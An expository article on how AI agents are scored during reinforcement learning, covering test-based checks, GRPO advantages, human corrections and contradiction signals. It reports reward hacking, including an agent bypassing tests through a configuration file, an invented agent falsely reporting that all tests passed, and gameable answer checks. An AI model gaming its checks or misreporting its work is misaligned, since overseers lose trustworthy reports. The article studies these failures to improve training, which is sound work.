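# Scoring AI agents by task outcomes, human corrections and their own contradictions

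## How an agent's episode becomes a training score

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by taking actions as well as writing text. It opens files, runs commands, calls other programs, reads what they return and chooses its next step, often for dozens of steps. Developers train such agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, a procedure scores the attempt, and a training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score can come from a program that inspects the result, such as a test suite, from people who correct the agent, or from contradictions in the agent's own output, such as a final report that does not match the log. Researchers disagree about how far to trust each source and which should prevail when they conflict.

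### Agents, episodes, policies and rewards

The vocabulary comes from older work on reinforcement learning. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines an environment as a system whose full state the agent cannot see. For a coding agent, that state includes every file in the repository (the project's collection of code) and every running process, but the agent has seen only the files it opened and the output of the commands it ran. It therefore acts on its history, the record of everything it has observed and done so far. The policy is the rule that gives each possible next action a probability given that history. In a language-model agent, the policy is the model and the actions are stretches of text. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts replies, code edits and tool calls among these actions.

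An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from the instruction to the final state. For software repair, *FC-SWE* (2026) defines an episode as starting from the repository's original state and ending once the tests have evaluated the agent's patch, the set of code changes it submits. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that in earlier chat training, an episode ends after a single response. Agent episodes are far longer. In ALFWorld, a simulated household that the agent navigates through text, one episode can run to 50 steps and over 20,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), according to *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025).

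Training adjusts the agent to raise a number called the reward. An environment can give a reward after every action, but coding tasks commonly give only one, at the end. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), that reward is 1 if the final patch passes the held-out tests and 0 if it does not. A task setting where a program can check the result like this is called a verifiable environment, and the program is called the outcome check.

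### One round of training

*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training round for coding agents at Amazon. Each task consists of a written issue, a repository at a fixed version, a software image and tests. The trainer starts a group of several attempts at the same task, each in its own sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can run commands and edit files. When the agent stops, the trainer extracts the patch, applies it in a separate sandbox made from the same image, and runs the tests there. A patch scores zero if it fails the tests or can't be applied. If the infrastructure breaks, the trainer retries, and if it still has no result, it starts a new attempt. The learner then uses the rewards from finished groups to update the model while other attempts are still running.

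The trainer leaves changes to test-configuration files out of the patch. An earlier agent had used such a file to bypass the tests. This is reward hacking, which means raising the reward in a way its designers did not intend, without doing the task better.

In two weeks, 122 of these training runs used 3.1 million sandboxes. Nobody reads attempts one by one at that volume. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic scoring, attributes the appeal of programmatic checks to their low cost, their independence from human annotation and the common assumption that they are hard to game.

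### From rewards to advantages

The learner has to turn a list of rewards into a direction for change. Amazon's system does this with group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. The standard method before it, proximal policy optimization, trained a second model, typically of comparable size to the first, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that model and takes the group's average as the expectation. Each attempt receives an advantage:

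advantage = (reward of the attempt − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If an agent attempts one task eight times and passes twice, the mean score is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each pass then has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.25 ÷ 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. This example uses the standard deviation formula that divides by eight, as Li and colleagues do. The other common convention divides by seven, which gives +1.62 and −0.54. *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice among the factors that affect how informative the estimate is.

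| Passes out of eight | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

For each token the agent wrote, the learner then divides the token's probability under the current model by its probability under the model that produced the attempt, and multiplies this ratio by the advantage. It updates the model to raise the sum of these products, which makes the tokens of above-average attempts more likely and those of below-average attempts less likely. Clipping removes any gain from moving a token's probability too far in one update. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that trains agents from everyday use, sets the limits at 20 per cent below and 28 per cent above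 the old probability. GRPO also adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference model.

The sum excludes text that came from the environment, such as file contents and error messages, because the agent did not write it. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) masks this text, and *CUA-SWE* (2026), which applies GRPO to whole software-development episodes, also excludes it.

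When every attempt in a group gets the same reward, the rewards provide no training signal. Whether all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, each reward equals the group's mean, so every difference from the mean is 0. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that, for pass-or-fail rewards, a GRPO step on one task equals the group's standard deviation multiplied by a contrast, which is the average direction that would make the passing attempts more likely minus the same average for the failing ones. For a given contrast, the update is therefore largest when half the attempts pass.

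Unanimous groups are common. If the agent solves a task with probability p, a group of G attempts is unanimous with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. With eight attempts, this is about 10 per cent for a task the agent solves one time in four, and 66 per cent for one it solves one time in twenty. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates for one small model. They found that 44 per cent of the problems would give no signal at a group size of eight, and 17 per cent would still give none at 64. For 11.2 per cent of the problems, no group size would help at the recorded rates, because the model had solved them always or never. The formula also applies to agent tasks, but these percentages do not, because they come from single-answer mathematics problems.

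Developers have several ways around this. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards unanimous groups and samples replacements, which took 3.5 times as much sampling in Bay and Yearick's simulated run. *FC-SWE* follows a failed attempt with a new one that starts from a clean repository but includes the failed patch and the test feedback. Another variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves unanimous groups at zero but drops GRPO's divisions by the standard deviation and by the length of each response. Without the first division, the two passes in the worked case get +0.75 and the six failures get −0.25, and the extra weight that GRPO puts on very easy and very hard tasks disappears.

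### Whole episodes and single steps

GRPO as described so far assigns the same advantage to every token in an episode. *TAPO* (2026) argues that this cannot distinguish what each action contributed. An agent that makes a mistake, recovers and succeeds gets the same credit for the mistake as for the recovery. A step-level reward, which scores one action within an episode, is meant to fix this.

Feng and colleagues illustrate the difference with web shopping. In one episode the agent opens the second item on a results page, finds it is the wrong product, goes back, opens the first item and completes the task. In another it clicks to the next page of results and never finds the product. All three clicks start from the same results page, so the trainer can compare them directly. It discounts later rewards, so an action scores lower the longer success takes to follow. Opening the first item therefore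 ranks highest, followed by opening the second item and then clicking to the next page. An episode-level advantage would have given both clicks in the successful episode the same value. Adding this comparison to the episode-level one raised performance over plain GRPO by more than 12 per cent on ALFWorld and more than 9 per cent on WebShop, a simulated online store.

The method depends on different attempts passing through identical states, which Wang and colleagues find rare in settings such as terminal work. They instead use a judge model to score each action +1, 0 or −1, based on the action and the user reply or tool output that followed. *DeepSeekMath* had already tried step-level rewards for mathematics, using a trained model to score each step of reasoning. Both approaches give a finer signal but rely on another model, whose scores can be wrong.

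### One invented episode, three signals

In this invented episode, a booking program reads 03/04/2026 as 4 March, although its customers write the day first, and a user asks an agent to fix the bug. The booking form's own date function calls a second function that many other parts of the program share. The agent edits the shared function, runs the test suite and reports that all tests ran and passed. No test failed, but the log lists one module, for imported files, as skipped. The user reads the change and writes, "You changed the wrong function. Fix the one in the booking form."

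The outcome check records a pass, so the reward is 1. It does not record which function changed or count the skipped module as a failure.

A correction is any human act that indicates the agent should have acted differently, and the user's message is one. It would probably become a vote of −1. Wang and colleagues' scheme assigns that vote to the action just before the message, which here is the final report, so tracing the objection back to the edit takes further work. The message also contains a directive hint, which is a short instruction on how the action should have differed. Here, the hint is to change the form's function and leave the shared one alone. If the user had written only "that's wrong", there would be a vote but no hint.

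A contradiction signal records the conflict between the report and the log. It can be computed from those two texts alone, without a test author or a user, but it doesn't show whether the bug is gone. Other signals in this family compare multiple attempts. For example, the majority-vote reward credits sampled answers that match the most common one.

The choice among these records changes the update considerably. Suppose the episode is one of the two passes in the group of eight. If the reward depends only on the tests, all the episode's tokens get an advantage of +1.73, including those of the false sentence in the report. If the user's objection overrides the tests and the reward drops to 0, the episode's advantage is −0.38, and that of the one remaining pass rises to +2.65. If the trainer instead subtracts half a point for the false report, the episode's advantage is +0.90, and training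 still makes the disputed edit more likely.

### False positives, false negatives and J

Each signal can give a false positive, by accepting a wrong result, or a false negative, by rejecting a right one. If the user is correct about the function, the passing tests gave a false positive. If the user misread the program and the shared function was at fault, a score based on the complaint would be a false negative. Both labels depend on what the designer meant the reward to measure. Gupta and Joshi make this point about mathematics, where a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning is a false positive only if the reward should reflect the reasoning. In the invented episode, a designer who cared only about the booking form might count the edit as right.

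Youden's index, or J, combines both errors in one number by subtracting the share of wrong results that a signal accepts from the share of right results that it accepts. J is 1 for a perfect signal, 0 for one that accepts everything or accepts results at random, and negative for one that accepts a larger share of wrong results than of right ones. Among the checkers that Gupta and Joshi survey, a rule-based one for a set of mathematics problems had 10.4 per cent false negatives and no false positives, so its J was about 0.90. A language model checking the same set had 16.2 per cent false negatives and 33.6 per cent false positives, so its J was about 0.50. With pass-or-fail rewards, J is also the average reward of right results minus that of wrong ones, which is why it recurs in the debate over whether noisy checks spoil training.

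### Four views of where the score should come from

One view is that the environment's own check should decide the score, because it tests the result directly and applies the same standard to every attempt. Another is that people's corrections should count towards the score, because users notice faults that nobody wrote a test for. Those who favour contradiction signals argue that a trainer can penalise an agent for conflicts in its answers and reports without any labels, and so can use these signals where there are no tests or users. A fourth view is that the signals should be combined, since each provides information about an episode that the others miss.

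## The view that the environment's own check should decide the score

Supporters of outcome-only reward want the score to depend only on what a program finds when the agent has finished, not on the agent's explanations or the route it took. Their main argument is that a programmatic check is harder to exploit during training than the usual alternative, a reward model, which is a neural network that learns from human judgements to predict how good an output is. Some of its predictions are wrong, and reinforcement learning favours whatever scores well, including outputs that score well by mistake. The longer training runs, the more of these mistakes the agent can learn to exploit. A test suite leaves less room for this because its result depends on how the code runs, not on what the agent writes about it.

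A good check also gives the same final state the same score every time. This matters in GRPO, which magnifies stray score differences within a group. If an agent fails a task eight times out of eight, a correct check returns eight zeros and the model does not change. If a judge model wrongly accepts one of the eight attempts, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, the highest possible in a group of that size, and training reinforces whatever the agent did in it. A program can make mistakes too, but it repeats them on identical results, so a developer can reproduce the fault and fix it.

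### From answer keys to agents

The method began with problems that have one right answer. *SmolTulu* (2024), a report on training a small language model, lists STaR (2022), TRICE (2023) and VinePPO (2024) as forerunners. In STaR, a model learned from its own reasoning on mathematics problems. *Tulu 3* (2024) then defined the method as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the name still used. It kept the existing training loop but replaced the reward model with a verification function.

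The Chinese company DeepSeek applied the same principle to its large models. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), its developers used rules wherever rules could check an answer, because rules resist manipulation. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a box so that a program could compare it with the known one. For programming puzzles, the developers used a compiler and test cases to check the model's code. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model, R1-Zero, whose training used only two rule-based rewards with equal weight, one for a correct answer and one for the required format. The developers did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had found these models prone to reward hacking in large-scale training.

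*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) goes further, claiming that verified rewards all but rule out reward hacking because no model can fool a compiler or a formal proof checker. Roitman's textbook, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), likewise says that programmatic checks remove reward-model error, but admits that incorrect code can pass weak tests.

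The survey's claim is too strong for agents. An agent with a terminal may have access to the program that scores it, unlike a language model that only answers questions. The Amazon agent that used a test-configuration file to bypass its tests could change the conditions under which they ran, so it did not need to trick a compiler. The claim is defensible only if the agent cannot reach the check and the check requires enough.

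### What a check inspects

The result of most agent tasks is a change in the environment, which cannot be scored against an answer key. The check has to be based on the state the agent left behind, and how much of that state can be inspected depends on the kind of environment.

In a **code repository with hidden tests**, the agent gets an issue and a copy of the project, but the trainer withholds the tests. If the agent could read them, it could write code that only returns the expected values. Developers can include tests that fail on the original code, to check whether the patch fixes the issue, and tests that already pass, to check whether it breaks anything they cover. Any patch that behaves correctly passes, even if it differs from the one a human programmer wrote.

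A terminal task can be scored by a script that checks only what remains after the agent stops. Suppose the instruction is to set up a nightly backup that keeps the last seven copies. There may be no patch to test, so the script runs on the same machine, triggers the backup eight times, counts the copies and opens one to check that it is readable. If the agent deleted someone's photographs to free disk space, it still passes unless the script also checks for the photographs.

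On a replica website, the agent clicks through pages as a customer would, and the check reads the database behind them. For an order, it can confirm that the record has the right product, quantity and address. Developers build replicas because an agent's purchases on a live site are real, the site may block automated visitors, and nobody can reset it between attempts.

An agent's tool use can be tested with a second language model that plays a customer from a script, such as someone who wants to return a pair of shoes and gives the order number only if asked. The agent has the shop's rules and tools to look up and change orders. When the conversation ends, a program compares the order database with the one that correct handling would have produced. If the return period has expired, the database should be unchanged, so an agent passes whether it refuses politely or never looks up the order.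 The comparison is repeatable, but the customer may volunteer the order number in one attempt and withhold it in the next, in which case some of the difference in scores will come from the customer.

### Making one task on a replica website

Writing such checks by hand would undo much of the saving. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) automated the work with a system called VeriEnv. A coding agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 receives screenshots of a real website and builds a copy, writing the pages, the server code, a database of realistic records and Python functions that query the site's data directly. It then opens the copy in an automated browser, records what is broken and repairs it. It also writes a script that resets the database.

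With the site running, a language model produces about 50 tasks for it. One task, on a copy of an apartment-rental site, goes through these steps:

1. The model writes an instruction: sort the listings in Columbus, Ohio, from cheapest to dearest, and give the name and minimum monthly rent of the first.
2. It writes a validation program that gets the same information through the Python functions. The program searches for Columbus, sorts by ascending price and asks for one result.
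3. The system runs the program. An error or an empty result would show that the task has no answer on this site. Here the program returns a listing.
4. The result becomes the condition for success. The agent's answer must include "The Charles at Bexley" and "2938".
5. After each episode, the check returns 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not.

The average site took 83.5 minutes and cost $3.60, or about seven cents a task, including debugging and task generation. Of 136 candidate sites, 97 ended up with working servers and tasks. The most common failures were missing start-up scripts and failed task generation.

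The program in step 3 can succeed on a task that an agent can't complete, because the program queries the data through its own functions while the agent has to use the pages. For example, the program can succeed on a site whose sort button does nothing. Chae and colleagues asked four graduate students to try a sample of 30 tasks, with two students on each. The students judged 90 per cent of the tasks doable and 76 per cent of the checks correct. The most common cause of faulty checks was that resetting the database filled it with new random records, so the stored answer no longer matched the site. An agent that read the page correctly would then score 0. Running the validation program again after the reset detects and corrects this fault.

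Another weakness is harder to remove because it lies in what the conditions test. Most of the example checks that Chae and colleagues list test the agent's answer, not the database. In one task, the agent has to sign in, save two products and report how many it has saved, and it passes if its answer equals "2". An agent that saved nothing and wrote "2" would pass. In another, the agent has to report how many cats a pet-adoption site lists. The check looks for "2" anywhere in the answer, so "12" would pass as well. In a third, the agent has to give Microsoft's ticker symbol, which a language model can do without opening the site. Chae and colleagues' format allows other checks, such as one on the address of the final page, and a query for the saved products would catch the agent that saved nothing in the first example.

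Training on these tasks still helped. Chae and colleagues sampled attempts, kept those that passed and trained the model to imitate them, rather than using GRPO. They then tested two small models on WebArena-Lite, a benchmark built on five realistic websites that were not in the training set. The success rate of Qwen3-4B rose from 7.9 to 13.9 per cent and that of LLaMA-3.2-3B from 3.0 to 12.7 per cent. Results generally improved as the researchers added training sites, so it helps that the sites are cheap to build.

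Chae and colleagues also compared VeriEnv with PAE, a method that generates tasks from real websites and has a vision-language model judge the attempts. VeriEnv's gains were larger and steadier, but the two methods use different sites, tasks and judges, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the programmatic check. Chae and colleagues do describe the kind of error that supporters of the outcome-only view warn about. An agent looking for a recipe may never reach the right page, but the model judge may still accept the attempt because the answer contains relevant-looking information.

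### Tasks that no agent could finish

Even an exact check can be useless if the task is impossible. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, had a language model generate 500 websites across six fields, including shopping, banking and healthcare, each with 15 to 30 pages and a set of tasks. They then searched each site for any sequence of actions, up to a fixed length, that would satisfy a task's completion condition, and found one for only 48.6 per cent of the tasks.

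One of the broken tasks was to buy a wireless mouse for under $30. The pages looked plausible, but the cart page was missing. The mouse cost $24.99 in the product list and $34.99 on its own page. The "Add to cart" button changed the screen but added nothing to the cart in the database. The check required an order with the status "placed", and no button on the site could set that status, so every attempt would have scored 0, however good the agent was.

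The effect on training depends on the method. Under GRPO with a final pass or fail, every attempt at an impossible task scores zero, so there is no update. This would waste the sampling on about half the tasks here. Zhang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization, which forecasts the reward and can predict the same reward for a broken shop as for a working one that looks the same. In the broken shop, the agent then falls short of the forecast whatever it does, and training makes correct actions less likely.

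Their repair process begins with fixed rules that find dead links, invalid records and unreachable pages. GPT-4 then examines each site in four roles, which cover structure, content, consistency between pages and whether the tasks can be completed. The system repairs the defects in order of importance and dependence, rechecks the affected parts and stops when every task has a working sequence of actions. This took 18 minutes per site and raised the share of feasible tasks to 94.8 per cent. With the rules alone, only 53.2 per cent of tasks were feasible, because most of the faults that blocked tasks were in how the pages worked together.

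The 94.8 per cent figure could be inflated because it comes from the same kind of search that guided the repairs. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote a separate search program, which found 92.9 per cent of a sample feasible, and replayed 240 tasks by hand, finding 91.7 per cent feasible. The researchers did the replaying themselves rather than using an outside auditor, but the three figures are close.

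They next trained the same small policy on different versions of the sites and tested it on three existing benchmarks: WebArena, the WebShop store, and MiniWoB++, a collection of short browser exercises. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Training | WebArena | WebShop | MiniWoB++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sites | 12.4 | 29.6 | 38.9 |
| Verified sites, reward only at the end | 14.7 | 37.2 | 48.5 |
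| Verified sites, with an added reward for progress | 18.6 | 43.8 | 55.4 |

When the reward came only at the end, the verified sites gave gains of 7.6 points on WebShop and 9.6 on MiniWoB++, both well beyond the margins of error of about three points. The 2.3-point gain on WebArena was within the margin of error. The policy chose from a list of page elements and had fewer than ten million parameters, hundreds of times fewer than the models that Chae and colleagues trained. The benefit may differ for a language-model agent, whose earlier training already covers how a shop works.

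Zhang and colleagues also put defects back into verified sites, one type at a time. Missing submit buttons and impossible completion conditions lowered success the most. Placeholder text and malformed prices were more common on the raw sites but lowered success less. A developer who judges a training site by its polish will therefore miss the most harmful defects.

### Checks before the end

The progress reward in the table's last row also comes from the environment. For the mouse task, the system checks five conditions: the agent has visited the product, the price is within the limit, the right item is in the cart, the checkout form is valid and the order is placed. If the five have equal weight, putting the right mouse in the cart raises progress by 0.2. The agent receives half of that, 0.1, minus a penalty of 0.01 for the step. On verified sites the policy had not seen in training, adding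 the progress reward raised success from 42.6 to 58.7 per cent.

Software has a ready source of such intermediate checks. A compiler reports errors before anyone runs a test. A language server, the program that supplies a code editor with definitions, types and warnings, updates its reports as the code changes. Yifan Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback*, turns these reports into a reward for each step. The method first computes a potential, a single number that measures progress. With the weights in the paper's worked examples, it is:

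potential = −0.5 × errors + 0.4 × safety + 0.1 × confidence

"Errors" is the number of problems that the tools report. "Safety", from 0 to 1, measures whether a proposed edit is ready to apply safely. "Confidence", also from 0 to 1, measures the certainty that the tool has found the code the agent meant. The reward for a step is the change in potential, minus 0.5 if the tool returns a failure such as an edit conflict.

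Suppose an agent prepares to rename a function. Errors fall from 5 to 2, safety rises from 0 to 1 and confidence rises from 0.70 to 0.94. The potential rises from −2.5 + 0 + 0.07 = −2.43 to −1.0 + 0.4 + 0.094 = −0.506, so the step earns 1.924. If an edit runs into a conflict and nothing else changes, the step earns −0.5.

Paying for the change in potential prevents an obvious trick. Consider the errors alone. An agent that goes from 5 errors to 2 earns 1.5. An agent that first breaks two more things, going from 5 to 7, and then cuts the count to 2 earns −1.0 + 2.5, which is again 1.5. A scheme that paid for every repair and ignored new errors would give this second agent 2.5, and an agent could collect reward indefinitely by adding errors and removing them. With potentials, the intermediate values cancel, and the total is the final potential minus the starting one. (This assumes that later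 rewards count as much as earlier ones.)

Ng, Harada and Russell published the general form of this method in 1999 and proved that it leaves the best policy unchanged. For episodes that end, the proof requires the potential to have the same value at every ending, usually zero. Without that condition, an agent can gain by finishing in a state with fewer reported errors, whether or not the task is done. At the weights above, deleting a piece of code that causes five errors would add 2.5 to the reward, more than the typical reward of 1 for passing a test suite. A trainer can shrink the weights or set the final potential to zero. With a final potential of zero, the extra rewards add up to the same total for every attempt from the same starting state, so they affect only the credit that individual steps receive. The 1999 result does not cover the penalty for tool failures, and Yifan Zhang acknowledges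 that this penalty may change which policy is best.

The method also compares error counts only when both cover the same part of the project, because an agent could otherwise lower its count by asking about a smaller file. Yifan Zhang proposes the reward as an addition to the final test and reports no training run with it, so its effect on an agent's performance is unknown. The reward would also miss some mistakes. A type checker would find nothing wrong with the booking program that reads 03/04/2026 as 4 March, because 4 March and 3 April are both valid dates.

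### What supporters concede

A final pass or fail carries at most one bit of information about the whole episode, and less when the result is predictable: about 0.29 bits if the agent passes one time in twenty. GRPO spreads this evenly over every action in the episode, and there may be a hundred. Useful actions appear more often in passing attempts, so training can eventually separate them from the rest, but only after many attempts. Although *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* expresses confidence in compilers, it lists this sparse feedback as a drawback of the method. Developers can add step-level rewards, but where the environment has no measure of progress, these bring back the errors of a scoring model.

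The same survey concedes that a model may learn solutions that pass the check but miss its purpose. A test covers only the cases its writer thought of. In the booking episode, the change to the shared function broke behavior that none of the tests that ran covered. Once the problem is known, a developer can add a test for it that runs on every later attempt, but until then training rewards the edit. Audits of existing test suites give some idea of how often this happens.

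A program can't tell from the final state whether an explanation is clear or a refusal is reasonable. DeepSeek ran into this limit with R1, the model that made rule-based rewards famous. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, describes how DeepSeek first trained R1's reasoning with rules alone. In the last stage, DeepSeek kept the rules for reasoning tasks and brought back learned preference models to score helpfulness and safety.

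## The view that people's corrections should enter the score

DeepSeek's fixed rules could not score helpfulness, which depends on what a particular person wanted. Supporters of corrections argue that the score should therefore include that person's corrections. Users know what they meant by a request, including what they didn't write down, and can object to work that passes every test, as the user in the booking episode did.

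A developer can have a second model play the user, as in the shoe-return tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that this introduces error. They work at Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, and they train its coding model, Composer. In their experience, a user's computer is far easier to simulate than the user. An agent trained with a simulated user learns to satisfy the simulation, including its mistakes, and training with real users removes that source of error.

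### What a correction evaluates and what it directs

A correction can show that the agent did something wrong and what it should have done instead. The booking user's message did both, ending with the direction "Fix the one in the booking form". Corrections vary in how much they do of each.

| Correction | What it evaluates | What it directs |
|---|---|---|
| Writing "that's wrong" | The work so far | Nothing |
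| Interrupting the agent | What it was doing at that moment | Nothing |
| Reverting a change | That change | A return to the earlier state |
| Rewriting the agent's code | The lines the user changed | The new lines |
| Taking over the controls of a robot | The movement just before | The movements that follow |

An evaluation is easy to convert into a number, which is all that reinforcement learning needs. A direction contains more information because it picks out one course of action from many. A single number can't represent that information, so a trainer has to turn the direction into something else, such as an example to imitate or a hint.

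The two parts of a correction, the evaluation and the direction, can also differ in quality. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) point out in *RLIF* that people often find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. Their example is a safety driver in a self-driving car who brakes hard just before a collision. The driver is right that something has gone wrong, but a car that copied the driver would learn to brake late and hard instead of avoiding the situation. A trainer who separates the two parts can keep the evaluation and discard the direction.

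### Praise and punishment from a human trainer

Researchers first studied this kind of teaching on small tasks, such as mazes, where a person watched an agent and pressed one key to reward it and another to punish it. The method appealed to them because someone who cannot program could still teach a machine. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, asked how the agent should use the key presses.

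Their earlier method, TAMER, fits a model that predicts how much reward a person would give to any action. Because people take time to react, it spreads each key press over the actions of the preceding moments. By design, the agent then takes the action with the highest predicted reward and ignores later rewards. This assumes that the trainer's praise for a step already reflects where the step leads. The trainer also has to guide every move, because the agent learns which steps people like but not what the goal is.

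The alternative is to have the agent treat the key presses as an ordinary reward and maximise their sum, which works only if a larger sum means a better-done task. People often break this link by giving more reward than punishment. Knox and Stone looked back at 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill. Of these, 45 had given more reward than punishment, and the other had given equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers praised more than they punished even though their agents could not clear ten lines a game.

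An agent that is praised at every step can score higher by never finishing its task. Suppose it can walk in a circle that earns an average of 0.5 a step, and each step counts for 99 per cent of the one before. The circle is then worth 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 50. Walking ten steps to the goal, with full praise of 1 for each, is worth less than 10, because the episode ends there. Knox and Stone call such loops positive circuits. They took the reward models of the 19 hill-climbing trainers and had a learner maximise each one. All 19 led to the worst possible performance when later rewards counted in full, and 18 did when each step counted for 99 per cent of the one before.

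Those trainers had been teaching short-sighted agents, so Knox and Stone repeated the test with 42 people who each taught a live agent to cross a maze. Agents again succeeded less often as they gave more weight to later rewards. Some trainers adapted by punishing more, but many still failed to get their agent to the goal. Far-sighted agents learned the maze once Knox and Stone sent them back to the start on reaching the goal and let training continue, so that finishing no longer ended their chance to earn praise.

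An office agent could have the same problem. If people thank it for each progress message and its score is the total number of thanks, it can raise its score by sending more messages before it finishes.

### Feedback that depends on how the agent already behaves

A person's reaction to an action also changes as the agent learns. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) recruited people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. They told each participant that the dog was already bad, alright or good at this. In the first two episodes, the bad dog walked through the green squares, the alright dog took a long way round and the good dog took the shortest permitted path. In the third, every dog took the long way round. Participants rated each step from −50 to 50.

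Participants rated the dog's improvement over its earlier behavior. Everyone saw the same first step in the third episode, but people who had watched a bad dog gave it 9.8 on average, while those who had watched an alright dog gave it −18.3 and those who had watched a good dog gave it −10.8. The ratings varied a good deal within each group, but the difference between the bad-dog group and each of the others was statistically clear.

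MacGlashan and colleagues point out that this resembles an advantage. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3. The middle action is an improvement of 1 if the agent nearly always takes the worst, but a decline of 1 once it has learned to take the best. A person who reacts to an action by comparing it with what they had come to expect has already subtracted a baseline, as GRPO does with the group's average.

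Their algorithm, COACH, therefore puts the rating straight into the update:

change in the model = learning rate × rating × gradient of the log-probability of the action

The gradient is the direction that would make the action more likely, so a positive rating reinforces the action and a negative one discourages it. Because people react with a delay of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, COACH applies each rating to an action taken a few steps earlier. MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to teach five behaviours to a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds.

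COACH assumes that trainers judge an agent's actions relative to how it currently behaves. If they do, their feedback goes out of date as the agent's behavior changes. For example, the owner of a badly behaved dog might praise it for taking the long way round because that is better than what it usually does. If a trainer stored that praise and reused it once the dog was behaving well, it would make the dog's behavior worse.

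### An intervention as a negative reward

Luo and colleagues' method, RLIF, requires less of the person. Someone watches a robot and steps in when it goes wrong, and may steer for a few steps before handing back control. The action just before the intervention gets a reward of −1, and every other action gets 0. Similarly, OpenClaw-RL's vote counts against the action before a user's complaint.

The learner estimates how much future intervention each action leads to, so it can attribute trouble to the earlier action that caused it rather than to the last action. In the booking episode, that would be the edit rather than the final report. The estimate requires experience of many similar situations, which a robot repeating one task gets but a coding agent often does not.

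RLIF assumes that people step in more often after bad actions than after good ones, but not that they then act well. The older approach, DAgger and its variants, trains the robot to imitate what the person does, so the robot learns to perform the task badly if the person does.

To test the difference, Luo and colleagues simulated helpers of varying skill. When a helper's own action looked better than the robot's by more than a set margin, the helper stepped in with high probability, such as 95 per cent. Otherwise it stepped in with the remaining probability, 5 per cent in this example. A separate value function judged which action was better, so a helper could judge actions well but perform them poorly. The table shows scores for the weakest helpers, on a scale where a reference expert scores 100. HG-DAgger is a variant in which the person takes over the controls.

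| Task | Helper's own score | RLIF | RLIF, random interventions | HG-DAgger | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | about 10 | 64.0 | 28.3 | 28.5 | 8.9 |
| Two-legged walking | about 20 | 102.9 | 19.1 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| One-legged hopping | about 15 | 108.0 | 75.1 | 25.2 | 19.5 |

Random interventions did worse on all three tasks, as expected if the timing carries the information. They still did fairly well on hopping, though results varied widely between runs, so timing can't explain the whole result there. The simulated helpers had good judgement, whatever their skill, and the robot learned less when Luo and colleagues made the value function less accurate.

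Their theory shows the same dependence. Call a policy's shortfall the amount by which it falls below the best possible one. The guarantees are then:

- RLIF: shortfall ≤ the smaller of the helper's and the critic's shortfalls + δε ÷ (1 − γ)
- DAgger: shortfall ≤ the helper's shortfall + δε ÷ (1 − γ)

The critic is the policy behind the person's judgement, δ is the margin they tolerate before stepping in, ε measures how often the learned policy departs from the helper or the critic, and γ is the weight on later rewards. RLIF's guarantee is always at least as strong as the other, and it is stronger when people judge better than they perform. The proof assumes that the person would not interrupt either the helper or the critic.

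With a person supervising a real robot arm, RLIF learned to fit a peg into a hole with 1.5 millimetres of tolerance, and it succeeded every time after six rounds of training, which took about 20 minutes. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with 95 per cent success after seven rounds. Writing a program to check whether a cloth is unfolded would be hard, but a person can see when the arm is about to miss the cloth.

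### Accepted and rejected suggestions in Cursor Tab

Robot experiments have one supervisor at a time, while Cursor has enough users to train its Tab model on their reactions all day. The model predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer accepts by pressing Tab. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles more than 400 million requests a day.

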